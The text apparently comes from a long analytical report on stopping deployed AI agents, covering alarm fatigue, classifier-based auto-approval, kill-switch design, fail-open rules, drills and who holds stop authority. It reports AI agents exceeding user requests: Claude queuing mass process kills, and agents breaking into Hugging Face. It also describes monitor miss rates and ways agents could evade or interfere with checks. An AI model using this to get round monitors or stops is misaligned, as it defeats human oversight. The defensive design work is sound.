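On-call engineers need several minutes to respond to an alarm, even when everything goes well. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a guide to running large online services, gives typical response times of 5 minutes for urgent systems and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. These are targets for starting work, after which the engineer must still find out what is wrong.

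An alert can also lead to nothing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, about two weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, and that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have been ample time under the 30-minute rule, provided the team had handled the page differently from the earlier alert.

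People ignore alarms partly because most alarms are false. Hospital staff have long had this problem, known as alarm fatigue. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, reported in 2013 that an estimated 85 to 99 per cent of alarm signals from medical devices needed no action. It linked 80 deaths over three and a half years to alarm-related events. A nurse can check whether an alarm is real by looking at the patient, but somebody judging a model may have to read a long transcript.

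#### Approving an agent's actions

The largest body of evidence about people supervising AI models comes from Claude Code, which traditionally asked for the user's permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that people are careless.

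A controlled test gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. Auto mode, a classifier that decides on the user's behalf, blocked 937 of the same commands.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
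| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If either the tester or the software could stop a command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the software alone. If both had to agree, they would have stopped 137, or 13 per cent. Requiring a person to confirm each stop would therefore have removed most of the software's benefit. Letting software suspend a model first and a person release it later avoids this, although a careless reviewer could still release a faulty model.

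Testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. They were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so the gap between them and the product that did better may be smaller for people protecting their own work. Anthropic sells that product, which is another reason to treat the comparison with caution. These caveats do less to explain why refusals fell during a session.

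People seem to do better with fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of its plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. A rejected plan may just be a poor one, but the difference is large enough to suggest that people read plans properly. An operator who wants a person to decide should send them only a few alarms, with the evidence attached.

#### Interrupting instead of approving

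As users gain experience, they more often let the agent act without approvals, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5 to about 9 per cent, where a turn is the agent's work from a user's message until it stops.

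Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise, but do so by stepping in when something goes wrong. That may be true, but few of the interruptions look like safety stops. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent of cases), and in another 17 per cent they found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. Even experienced users leave more than 90 per cent of the agent's steps uninterrupted, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

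Interrupting works for mistakes that somebody can undo. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Interrupting the agent a minute after one of these would have been useless, so a check has to block such actions before they happen.

### A hybrid in daily use

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that uses a classifier to block dangerous actions and brings in a person when the classifier keeps blocking the agent. The agent can read files and edit those inside the user's project folder without a classifier check. Most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to the classifier first. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't talk the classifier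 into approving something dangerous.

The classifier's fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about the same evidence and often allows the action.

After a block, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason for the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, the program stops the model and prompts the user, who goes back to approving actions by hand. If the agent is running from a script with no user present, the program ends the process.

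Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions before the later trial with paid testers.

| Test set | Number | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary actions | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user had asked | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

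The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17 per cent figure is based on about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to tidy up some proposed code doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history.

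Researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich tested this weakness. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes their 128 scenarios, which covered jobs such as deleting old code branches or restarting a service, with requests that varied in precision. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions that the researchers classed as dangerous (81 per cent) and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones. Some of the 115 may have been edits in the project folder, which never reach the classifier, and the test used an earlier version than the one Anthropic later made the default. Even so, auto mode appears to be good at stopping plainly dangerous commands but poor at judging vague permission.

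How well the limit of three refusals works depends on the same miss rate. If an agent makes three separate dangerous attempts and the classifier misses each with a probability of 17 per cent, it blocks all three 57 per cent of the time. In the other 43 per cent of cases, at least one attempt gets through before the program would stop the session. At a miss rate of 81 per cent, the classifier would block all three less than 1 per cent of the time. The limit is therefore a useful backstop against an agent that keeps trying obvious routes, but it doesn't make up for a weak classifier.

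False alarms should seldom end a session. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, an agent would need about 5,000 checked actions to collect 20 mistaken refusals, unless one misunderstanding caused many of them. Anthropic can accept an imperfect classifier here because an agent that is wrongly blocked usually only has to try again. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to production systems themselves.

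### Losing money faster than people can diagnose

Other industries have decades of experience with automatic stops. Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm, showed how much lacking one can cost when it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, explained what happened in an order of October 2013.

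A technician had copied new code to seven of Knight's eight trading servers but missed the eighth. On that server, a setting meant for the new code activated a disused function, which kept sending orders without registering that it had already filled them. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight traded more than 397 million shares.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm hadn't designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them. The tool that tracked the firm's holdings relied on people to watch it. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control stopped trading when the account exceeded it. Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused the old function to run on those too.

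Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. Even if a needless halt had cost it $100,000 a minute, the suspend-or-wait rule would have justified stopping once the probability of a fault reached 1 per cent. The failed repair is also a good reason to suspend a system before trying to fix it.

Knight's software could have compared the value of the firm's holdings with a fixed limit. The refund agent's payments can be checked the same way, but there is no exact number to check for bad medical advice. Knight also paid for its own mistake, whereas a model often harms someone other than the company that decides whether to stop it.

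### Rockets that decide to destroy themselves

Rocket launches moved from a human trigger to an automatic one. For decades, a safety officer on the ground followed the rocket's track and sent a radio command to destroy it if it threatened populated areas. In an automated system, computers on board compare the rocket's position and speed with limits that engineers loaded before launch, and they set off explosives if the rocket breaks one of those limits. SpaceX first relied on such a system for a Falcon 9 launch in February 2017, after earlier flights on which the system calculated decisions but could not carry them out. The shop would test its health check in a similar way, running it for four weeks before letting it stop the agent.

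An automated system can react faster than a person. A rocket travelling at 2 kilometres a second covers 10 kilometres while an officer takes five seconds to react. The automated system also needs less equipment on the ground. People can also stop a rocket by mistake. In May 2017, safety officials destroyed Rocket Lab's first Electron rocket, which was flying normally, because badly configured ground equipment had lost its data.

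An automatic trigger still needs a mechanism strong enough to carry out the stop. When SpaceX's first full Starship went out of control in April 2023, the automated system fired its explosives as intended, but they were too weak to destroy the vehicle quickly. By Elon Musk's account, it took about 40 seconds to break up.

Rockets and models differ mainly in how well a detector can recognise danger. Engineers can define a dangerous flight path with physics and a map, while people disagree about what a model may say. But a model is easier to stop automatically in another respect, because a person can reverse a mistaken suspension within minutes. Nobody can restore a destroyed rocket, so its system must almost never be wrong.

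### Trading halts and the pull of a known threshold

Stock exchanges use automatic halts that people can anticipate. American exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent, except late in the day. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market until the next day. The 7 per cent threshold triggered halts on four days in March 2020.

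China introduced a similar system on 4 January 2016, with a 15-minute halt when its main index of large companies moved by 5 per cent and closure for the day at 7 per cent. The market reached both thresholds on the first day. On 7 January, it fell 5 per cent within about a quarter of an hour of opening, then reached the 7 per cent threshold within a couple of minutes of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the system that night.

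Many people blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it and so trigger it. The two Chinese thresholds were only 2 percentage points apart, which left little room for trading to settle after the first halt. Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing (2024) use a mathematical model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* to show how a halt can make prices more volatile as they approach the threshold and more likely to reach it.

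Evidence from real markets is mixed. Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay (2003) studied daily price limits on shares in Taiwan and found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, but only weak evidence that they did so towards the lower one. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where a share that reaches its limit goes into a short auction. The effect may therefore depend on what traders expect to lose when the halt begins.

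The comparison is loose, because an AI model's breach rate doesn't normally rise as a result of customers expecting a stop. But customers who see a suspension coming might rush large jobs through. An attacker who knows the threshold could stay just below it, or cross it deliberately to cut off everyone else's service. A capable agent might also change its behaviour if it could see how many refusals it had left. It makes sense to hide the exact count from the agent and to limit how much one user's conversations can contribute to a stop that affects everyone.

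Like a circuit breaker's half-open state, reopening after a fixed break would be a poor pattern for a model.

### Objections to automatic stops

An automatic check may lack the context that makes an action acceptable. For example, the shop might announce that it will refund a recalled lamp without asking for its return, and a check that hasn't been updated for the recall would flag those refunds as wrong. A person would probably recognise the reason in a minute. That is a good reason to have someone review the suspension soon afterwards, but a weak reason to leave the tool running until then, because the check would flag a real fault in the same way. The shop can also reduce the problem by requiring staff to update the check before they announce such a change.

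When people disagree about what counts as a fault, a grader that stops the agent enforces the opinion of whoever wrote its instructions. The operator can limit automatic stops to rules that everyone accepted beforehand, such as the ban on sending out customer records, and leave disputed cases to people. However, some serious harms will be among the disputed cases and will continue while people argue.

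The strongest objection concerns users who depend on the model. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* notes that a shutdown could disrupt critical services. If an emergency call centre uses a model to translate for callers, a false trip could delay an ambulance, and c may then exceed h for most faults. The rule then suspends the model only at a much higher probability. A fallback, such as human interpreters on call, lowers c again. But dependence can also raise h, because a wrong translation would hurt the callers who rely on it.

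Software can also miss the fault. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports a test of Anthropic's monitoring for sabotage, in which 40 simulated attacks each went through ten trials. Half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and the monitoring caught only eight attacks every time. Automatic stops should therefore supplement a human trigger, and anyone authorised to stop the model should be able to do so even when every automatic check is passing.

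### Objections to waiting for people

An agent can do a lot of damage before anyone opens the alert. Anthropic reports that in one internal case, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Even the five-minute response in Google's book would have been too slow. Some faults do damage more slowly. Anthropic's routing error in 2025 lasted for weeks, and a person who had connected the complaints with the change in routing would have had plenty of time to act.

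The number of alarms is a separate problem. If a service has a million conversations a day and its software flags one in a thousand, reviewers receive 1,000 alerts a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes 83 hours, a full day's work for more than ten people. OpenAI filters alarms with more software before they reach a person. Classifiers that need little computing power pass suspicious activity to increasingly thorough automated investigators, and the system pages staff only for the worst cases. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models use to generate output. This makes human review possible on a large scale, but people never see a fault that the early stages miss.

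Commercial pressure may be the hardest of these problems to solve with better tools. The engineer on call can see exactly what a stop will cost the company, while the harm is uncertain and may fall on strangers, so the engineer is tempted to ask for one more test before acting. An automatic trigger removes that temptation during the incident, but the same pressure can lead a company to set the threshold too high, or to raise it after the first expensive false trip. A written threshold helps because the company has to choose it before knowing which customers a stop will affect, and other people can later see who changed it and when.

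## Whether the stop should depend on the health check

A written threshold settles when software may stop the shop's refund agent, but not whether a person may stop it while the software reports that all is well. The shop could adopt any of these rules:

- A failed check is enough to stop the agent, without a person.
- A failed check is required before anyone may stop the agent.
- A person may stop the agent whatever the check reports.

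A shop can let a failed health check stop the agent and also let people stop it whenever they choose. If the shop requires a failed check before any stop, people can't stop the agent while it is passing the check.

### What a required check costs

Suppose the health check detects 90 per cent of serious faults and automatically stops the agent, while staff independently notice 60 per cent from complaints and payment records. If staff can stop the agent whenever they notice a fault, the shop stops it in 96 per cent of serious faults. If staff need a failed check first, the figure falls to 90 per cent, because the agent has already been stopped in every case where they are allowed to act. The human stop is useful mainly for faults that the check misses, and staff can't use it for those under this rule. If the check breaks and passes everything, neither the software nor the staff can stop the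 agent.

The rule does guard against careless and malicious stops. An engineer may misread a dashboard, or an angry employee may switch off the agent. Suppose this happens twice a year, and each wrongful stop causes a half-hour outage that costs the shop £1,000 a minute. A required check would save up to £60,000 a year. But if the check misses a fault that does £5,000 of harm a minute, and staff need six extra hours to find another way to stop the agent, that one fault costs £1.8 million. On these figures, the rule saves money only if such a fault occurs less than once in 30 years. The figures are invented, but the harm from a wrongful stop normally ends when somebody restores the service, while the harm from a fault that nobody is allowed to stop has no such limit.

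Simpler measures can prevent wrongful stops. Factories put a shroud around an emergency button so that nobody presses it by accident. The shop can ask for confirmation, record who stopped the agent and alert their colleagues at once. Where a wrongful stop could endanger people, as with a model that translates emergency calls, a second person is a better safeguard than a health check, because a person can judge faults that the check was not built to recognise.

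It makes sense to require evidence before an irreversible step, such as deleting a model's weights. The operator can suspend the model first and then take as long as necessary to examine the evidence.

### The manual stop in factories and reactors

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard ISO 13850, requires an emergency stop to work at all times and to override every other function of the machine, except protective ones such as fire suppression. A single human action must trigger it, and the design must let the person pressing the button do so without first considering the consequences. The stop holds until a person resets it, and the reset must not start the machine. The emergency stop must supplement guards and other safety functions, not replace them.

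Nuclear power stations have the same arrangement on a larger scale. Their protection systems automatically shut down the reactor or take other action when a measurement leaves its permitted range. IEEE 603, an engineering standard that US rules incorporate, also requires a manual control in the control room for every automatic protective action. *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* (2008), a draft guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recommends that the manual control be independent and share as little equipment as possible with the automatic system, preferably only the devices that carry out the action. No single failure should disable the action by either route. In a digital system, the manual control should connect downstream of the computers' outputs, so that it still works if the computers fail. The NRC published the revised guide in 2010.

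A system with a manual control may still need an automatic one. The draft normally expects operators to have 30 minutes to analyse and respond to a problem if they rely on manual control alone.

The main reason for these rules is that the designers of an automatic system can't foresee every danger. This applies to a hosted model too, since its possible faults are harder to list than those of a metal press. The NRC was also concerned that identical software can fail in the same way everywhere at once. That concern applies to a behavioural check, which consists entirely of software and often uses another AI model as its grader.

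The comparison is weaker in another respect, because a worker at a press can see a trapped hand, while the engineer on call for a model usually sees a dashboard. If the dashboard shows only the results of the health check, and the check wrongly passes the model, the engineer can stop the model but has no reason to. The shop therefore has to send complaints and payment records to the engineer without passing them through the check.

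Stopping a model may also leave people without a service they need, whereas a stopped press is usually safe. ISO's rule that nobody should have to weigh the consequences when pressing the stop button works only if someone has done so beforehand and prepared a fallback.

Finally, the shop's stop has to cross networks and reach computers that belong to other companies, whereas a factory can run a wire from the button to the motor's power supply. The nearest equivalent to the NRC's downstream connection is a control at the last point before the harm. To stop refunds, for instance, a manager could log in to the payment company's website and cancel the agent's access key, which would work even if the agent program, the grader and the shop's gateway had all failed.

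### When the check gives no answer

A check sometimes returns no usable result, perhaps because the grader has crashed or its supplier has an outage. A fail-open check then leaves the agent running, while a fail-closed check stops it.

AWS's *How Amazon Route 53 averts failover problems* explains why Amazon uses a form of fail-open. Route 53 directs users to the servers behind a web address and, like Amazon's load balancers, keeps sending users to those servers when all of them appear unhealthy. One reason is that the health checks may be wrong. For example, according to AWS's manual, the Network Load Balancer's encrypted health checks fail on any server that accepts only TLS 1.3, a recent version of the web's encryption protocol. If an operator changed every server to that setting, all the checks could fail while customers noticed nothing.

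Overload is another reason. If it makes all three servers fail their health checks one after another, Route 53 sends traffic to all three again, because overloaded servers can still handle some requests.

The suspend-or-wait threshold, c / (h + c), also explains why this works. Sending a customer to a failed server does hardly more harm than sending them nowhere, so h, the harm from a faulty service, is close to zero and the threshold is close to 100 per cent. The operator loses almost nothing by continuing, even if the servers really have failed.

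A behavioural fault changes both parts of this reasoning. First, h is large, because a wrong refund or dangerous advice is worse than no answer. Second, when ten ordinary servers fail a check together, the operator has good reason to suspect the check, because ten separate breakdowns at once are unlikely. But ten replicas of one model share weights and instructions, and a fault in either would explain their failing together just as well as a broken grader would.

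Suppose that on the day after a change, the agent has a 1 per cent chance of being faulty and the grader has a 1 per cent chance of being broken. If all the replicas fail the health check, a faulty agent and a broken grader are equally likely explanations. With h at £5,000 and c at £1,000, the operator should suspend the agent whenever the probability of a fault is above one in six, as it is here. On a quiet day, the chances might be 1 in 10,000 for a faulty agent and 1 in 1,000 for a broken grader. The same result would then mean that a fault was only about 9 per cent likely, and the operator should first test the grader on conversations that people have already graded.

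Amazon's engineers have doubts about failing open even for ordinary servers because it is hard to test fully, according to Cui's summary in *Amazon Builders' Library in Focus #6*. Where failing open is not built in, they limit automation so that it cannot remove every server, and call in people instead. An operator of a model should call in people too, but where the harm justifies it, software should suspend the model while they investigate.

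#### Choosing for each function

Missing results need a separate calculation. If the grader is unavailable 0.1 per cent of the time, the agent runs unchecked or has to be stopped for about 526 minutes a year. Stopping it for all of those minutes would cost about £526,000 at £1,000 a minute. If a real fault is present only one minute in 10,000, leaving the agent running (failing open) would cause an expected £263 of harm, so failing open looks far better.

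That result assumes that the grader's outages are unrelated to the agent's faults. If one outage in five accompanies a real fault, perhaps because a bad update has broken both the grader and the agent, leaving the agent running costs about £526,000 and stopping it needlessly costs about £421,000. People can provoke safety filters into denying service, and a model might interfere with its monitor, so a failed check or a missing answer is not always an accident.

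A time limit is a reasonable compromise. If the agent may run for five minutes without a health check result, a fault costing £5,000 a minute can cost at most £25,000 in that time. Most brief outages of the health check would pass without affecting customers.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from six security agencies in five countries, recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default, and that part of a service keep running when some functions fail. The shop can do both by setting a different limit for each function.

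| Function | Time allowed without a result | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about delivery | 4 hours | Customers get a web form |
| Explaining the refund policy | 1 hour | The agent sends a fixed text that staff have approved |
| Paying refunds | 5 minutes | The refund tool goes off and requests go to staff |
| Sending customer records to a new address | None | The network blocks the transfer |

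### A sound rocket and a lost signal

The flight safety officers who ended the first Electron flight in May 2017 were following a fail-closed rule. Rocket Lab had hired them from White Sands Missile Range, a US Army test site. Roberts (2018) explains in *White Sands Flight Safety Officials Play Role in Space Milestone* that such officers rely on a continuous prediction of where the pieces would land if something went wrong. They can't make that prediction without knowing where the rocket is.

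Four minutes after lift-off, at an altitude of 224 kilometres, the tracking equipment temporarily lost contact with the rocket. The officers followed their standard procedure and terminated the flight. The rocket's termination system shuts down its engines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017).

The rocket had been on course for orbit. In an account published by SpaceNews, Rocket Lab traced the loss of contact to a contractor's device that converted radio signals into position data. The contractor had not switched on forward error correction, which repairs damaged signals, so much of the position data was corrupt. Rocket Lab's own equipment had no similar loss. When investigators replayed the recorded signal through correctly configured equipment, the problem disappeared.

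The officers' rule was defensible, because a rocket that nobody can track may be heading for a town, and there may be no time to find out. The weakness was in the equipment that supplied the data. A second source of tracking data might have shown the officers that only the signal had failed, although they would have needed to trust that source. Rocket Lab's own feed was accurate, but the company had an interest in keeping its rocket in the air.

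The shop has an easier problem because it can restart its agent after a false trip, but a second source of evidence would still reduce needless stops. If the grader stops responding but the payment company's records show only normal refunds, the shop can reasonably allow more time than if both sources have stopped responding. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. The shop could also run the investigators' test in advance, sending recorded conversations with known faults through the whole check to make sure the alarm arrives.

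### Permission that lapses

A stop command can fail to arrive. A dead-man arrangement avoids this by giving the model permission to run for a limited time, after which it stops unless somebody or something has renewed the permission. The name comes from the control that a train driver has to keep holding to prevent the brakes from coming on.

For the refund agent, the gateway to the payment company could accept requests only while a permission is valid. The health check renews the permission every 5 minutes after a pass, and each renewal lasts 16 minutes. If the check stops working, the agent loses access to payments 11 to 16 minutes later, even if nobody can reach the agent. Access ends only after three missed renewals in a row. If each renewal independently has a 1 per cent chance of failing, this would needlessly stop refunds about once in ten years. But any outage of the renewal service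 longer than 16 minutes would also stop refunds, so the shop needs staff who can take over.

The timer has to be outside the agent's control, because a timer inside the agent program would depend on the component that may have failed. A gateway that refuses requests after the deadline works even if the agent program ignores the deadline. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommend that when an agent passes its authority to another agent, the grant should have an explicit expiry time and the system should record who gave it.

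A person, rather than software, could renew the permission, but a manager who had to do this every 15 minutes would probably become less careful, as Claude Code's testers did. Renewing it once each working day, after reading a short report, is more realistic and ensures that a forgotten agent eventually stops.

A dead-man arrangement stops the agent if the health check stops reporting, but not if the check keeps passing a faulty agent, because each pass renews the agent's permission. The shop therefore still needs a separate human stop. It should cancel the current permission as well as block renewals, or the agent could go on paying refunds for up to 16 minutes.

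### Failures with a common cause

Having both an automatic stop and a manual one is worthwhile only if they seldom fail at the same time. Suppose each fails in 5 per cent of emergencies. If the failures are independent, both will fail in 1 emergency in 400. If a tenth of each one's failures come from a shared cause that disables both, and the rest are independent, both will fail in about 1 in 140.

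*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) looks for causes of this kind in a coding agent that a developer uses internally. It uses a method from aviation and other industries that traces how each control could fail even if no component breaks. The researchers worked from public documents, not operating records, and a language model proposed many of the scenarios, so the results are a useful list of scenarios to test but do not show how often any of them happens.

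The agent and its grader can fail for the same reason, for example when both are built on the same model. The grader may then share the agent's blind spots, and Carlucci and colleagues point out that adjusting the alert threshold can't correct them. They recommend that developers establish and maintain evaluation criteria, monitoring tools and training data independently of the system being evaluated. The shop would go against this advice if it let the refund agent write its own test prompts or edit the copy of the refund policy that the grader reads.

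People can also weaken several safeguards together. A single team may set the agent's permissions, the grader's threshold and the rules for human review. If false alarms annoy that team and delay its work, it may relax all three over a few months, with a sensible reason each time. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the number and age of exceptions to the rules, which would reveal this drift. They also warn that replacing the model can immediately make a monitor obsolete, since its settings were chosen for the old model.

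Shared infrastructure is most dangerous when its failure disables the stop but not the agent. If the whole data centre loses power, the agent stops too. But if the login service fails, staff may be unable to open the control panel while the agent continues in a session that began earlier. A network break can have the same effect. AWS describes how internet partitions, in which large regions lose contact with one another, can cause its own systems to give different results when checking whether a server is healthy. A monitor cut off from the agent by such a break could not detect that the agent was still serving customers.

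The stop command may also depend on the system it is supposed to stop. The failures below come from the list Carlucci and colleagues compiled, with the refund agent as the example.

| Failure | What could happen at the shop | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent program has to cooperate | It freezes and never acts on the request to shut down | Let the operating system or cloud provider end it |
| The command passes through another controller | The check program has crashed and never forwards it | Give staff a direct route to the cut-out |
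| The control path is broken | The control panel can't reach the gateway | Keep a second route, such as the payment company's website |
| The agent has a saved credential | It keeps paying after staff remove its permission | Cancel the credential where the payment company checks it |
| The command reaches the wrong copy | Staff stop the test agent and the live one continues | Give each agent its own name and confirm the result from outside |
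| Jobs that the agent started survive | A scheduled script sends refunds overnight | List and end those jobs separately |

Carlucci and colleagues derive three constraints on shutdown. The first forbids any technical or operational dependency that would prevent a safe rollback or an emergency shutdown at any point. If such a dependency appears, the operator must detect it and restore the ability to stop the model before the model takes any more safety-relevant actions. If losses have already occurred because nobody could stop the model, the operator must use other means, such as ending the program at the infrastructure level, isolating its network or cancelling its credentials, and then redesign the system before deploying it again.

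Staff should be able to stop the agent without relying on the health check. If the stop itself breaks, the shop must restore it, and the agent shouldn't be able to pay refunds until it works again. The shop can enforce this by testing the stop regularly and turning off the refund tool whenever the test fails.

### A drill that proves the stop works

The shop should run the drill on the live agent at a quiet hour, because a test copy may have different credentials and network routes. With 500 refund requests a day, a ten-minute interruption would affect three or four customers on average and fewer at night. The Australian guidance also recommends testing the procedures for containing and recovering from a compromised agent. A drill for the refund agent could go as follows.

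1. Prepare the fallback, and start a harmless test job through the agent that writes a line to an outside log every second.
2. Set the health check to report that the agent is healthy, so that the drill tests whether the human stop really works without it. Keep a separate observer watching for real faults.
3. Send the person on duty a realistic complaint about duplicate refunds, through the channel that customers use.
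4. Let that person decide what to do and stop the agent with the normal controls.
5. Try to reach the agent by every route, use its old credentials on a harmless request, and try to start it again.
6. Look for surviving jobs and half-finished refunds.
7. Reset the stop, confirm that the reset alone doesn't restart the agent, and return the health check to normal before restoring the service.

The shop should repeat the drill with the main control panel switched off, so that staff have to use the second route. In another run, it should cut off the renewals without using the stop, to confirm that the agent's permission lapses on time.

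An observer should record the time of each event separately, because a single overall time would not show where a delay occurred. The limits below are examples for the refund agent. A system that could do more damage each minute would need shorter limits.

| Event | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| The person on duty opens the complaint | Within 5 minutes of its arrival |
| That person triggers the stop | Within 10 minutes of its arrival |
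| The agent sends its last reply | Within 1 minute of the trigger |
| The agent's last tool action takes place | Within 1 minute of the trigger |
| Every old credential stops working | Within 5 minutes of the trigger |
| The last job the agent started ends | Within 5 minutes of the trigger |
| Staff serve the first customer through the fallback | Within 15 minutes of the trigger |

The shop passes the drill only if it meets every limit on every route and every attempt to restart the agent during the stop fails. Averaging the results would be misleading, because the agent needs only one working credential to keep sending money.

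A few successful drills are weak evidence of reliability. After 12 monthly drills without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Staff can't respond to a surprise drill every day, but software can test the mechanical part of the stop daily on a spare copy of the agent that uses the same controls. A year of those tests without a failure would reduce the upper limit to about 0.8 per cent, though only for the parts that the spare copy shares with the live agent.

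An outside verifier should choose the time of a drill and should not learn who is on duty until it begins, because a rehearsed team will look faster than it is. The verifier should also collect evidence that the shop can't edit. The payment company's log shows when refunds stopped, and a script that messages the agent every minute, like the one Willison ran on Fable 5, shows when the agent stopped answering.

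The verifier would then ask for a list of every copy of the agent, every route to it and every credential it holds, and compare the list with the cloud provider's bills and access records. If something is missing from the list, the drill probably didn't stop it. The verifier should also ask for records of failed drills, the repairs that followed, and any changes to the model, tools or routing since the last successful drill. A long record without any failures may mean the drills were too easy.

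Publishing the full records would help an attacker find the gaps. Carlucci and colleagues therefore recommend that developers give the records to an auditor in confidence and publish only summary figures, such as the share of activity they monitor and the time from alert to intervention.

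## Who may stop a model and who may restart it

A drill can show that the controls work, but the person on duty also needs permission to use them. The shop has to decide who may stop its agent and whether the same people may restart it. The candidates differ in what they see, how fast they act and which copies of the model they can reach. The times below are rough estimates for organisations that have prepared.

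| Candidate | What they can see | Time to act | What they can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Their own conversation | Seconds | Their own session |
| Deployer | Complaints, tool logs and payment records | Minutes to hours | Its own agent, gateway and credentials |
| On-call engineer | Alerts and dashboards | Minutes | Whatever the company allows, up to the whole service |
| Safety team | Test results and flagged conversations from many customers | Hours, or minutes if on call | Often nothing without an engineer's help |
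| Executives and board | Reports from staff, and the cost of an outage | Hours for executives, days for a board | Everything the company runs |
| Cloud host | Machines, traffic and bills, but rarely conversations | Minutes, once it decides | Every copy on its own machines |
| Outside evaluator | Its own tests and whatever the developer shares | Days to weeks | Usually nothing directly |
| Government | Incident reports and intelligence about several companies | Hours to weeks | Any company it can lawfully order |

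Users are the first to see a bad reply, and a user who ends a session by mistake loses very little. But users often don't realise that a reply is bad. In Anthropic's trial, most testers approved a dangerous command that was displayed to them. A single complaint should be enough to pause one conversation or one refund, and a cluster of similar complaints should page someone with wider powers.

The deployer finds the consequences of its agent's actions in its own records, such as refunds for orders that never existed. It may wait too long to stop the agent because the agent does the work of staff the company no longer employs. It may also stop the agent for trivial reasons, but other companies' agents would keep running.

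The on-call engineer is usually the person who can act on the whole service fastest, and managers can easily influence when that engineer stops the model. Engineers will wait for more evidence if outages count against them and missed faults don't, but will stop the model at the first odd reply if only missed faults count.

A safety team can recognise a fault that each deployer has seen only once. Its members have less to lose from an outage than sales staff do, so they are more likely to act but also more likely to underestimate what customers lose. If they can only recommend a stop, the faulty model may keep running while they persuade someone else to stop it.

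Executives can weigh all the consequences of a stop, but they hear about the fault second-hand and are responsible for revenue. They may also stop a harmless model because of bad publicity. A board is better suited to setting the rules and approving a difficult restart than to triggering a stop at night.

The cloud host can shut down a copy of the model even when the developer's own controls have failed, which makes it a useful backup. It would have to rely on someone else's judgement of the model's behaviour. The host earns money while the model runs, which gives it a reason to stop the model too late, and it may sell a competing model, which would give it a reason to stop the model too readily. The developer and host can agree in advance whose request the host will obey and how it will confirm that the request is genuine.

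Outside evaluators don't earn money from the model's customers, but they often depend on the developer for access and future work. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. That pressure could make them slow to report a fault. Evaluators can contribute more to a restart than to an emergency stop, because a restart allows time for tests.

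A government can compare incidents at several companies and act against a company that refuses to stop its model. But it usually knows less about the model than the developer does. Officials may stop a model too readily, because they would be blamed more for a disaster than for an unnecessary outage. They may also act too late if departments disagree about the evidence or want to protect an important national company.

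### Many may stop, few may restart

Suppose ten people watch a model, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a serious fault within an hour. Letting any of them stop the model, rather than only one, raises the chance that somebody will do so in that hour from 30 to 97 per cent.

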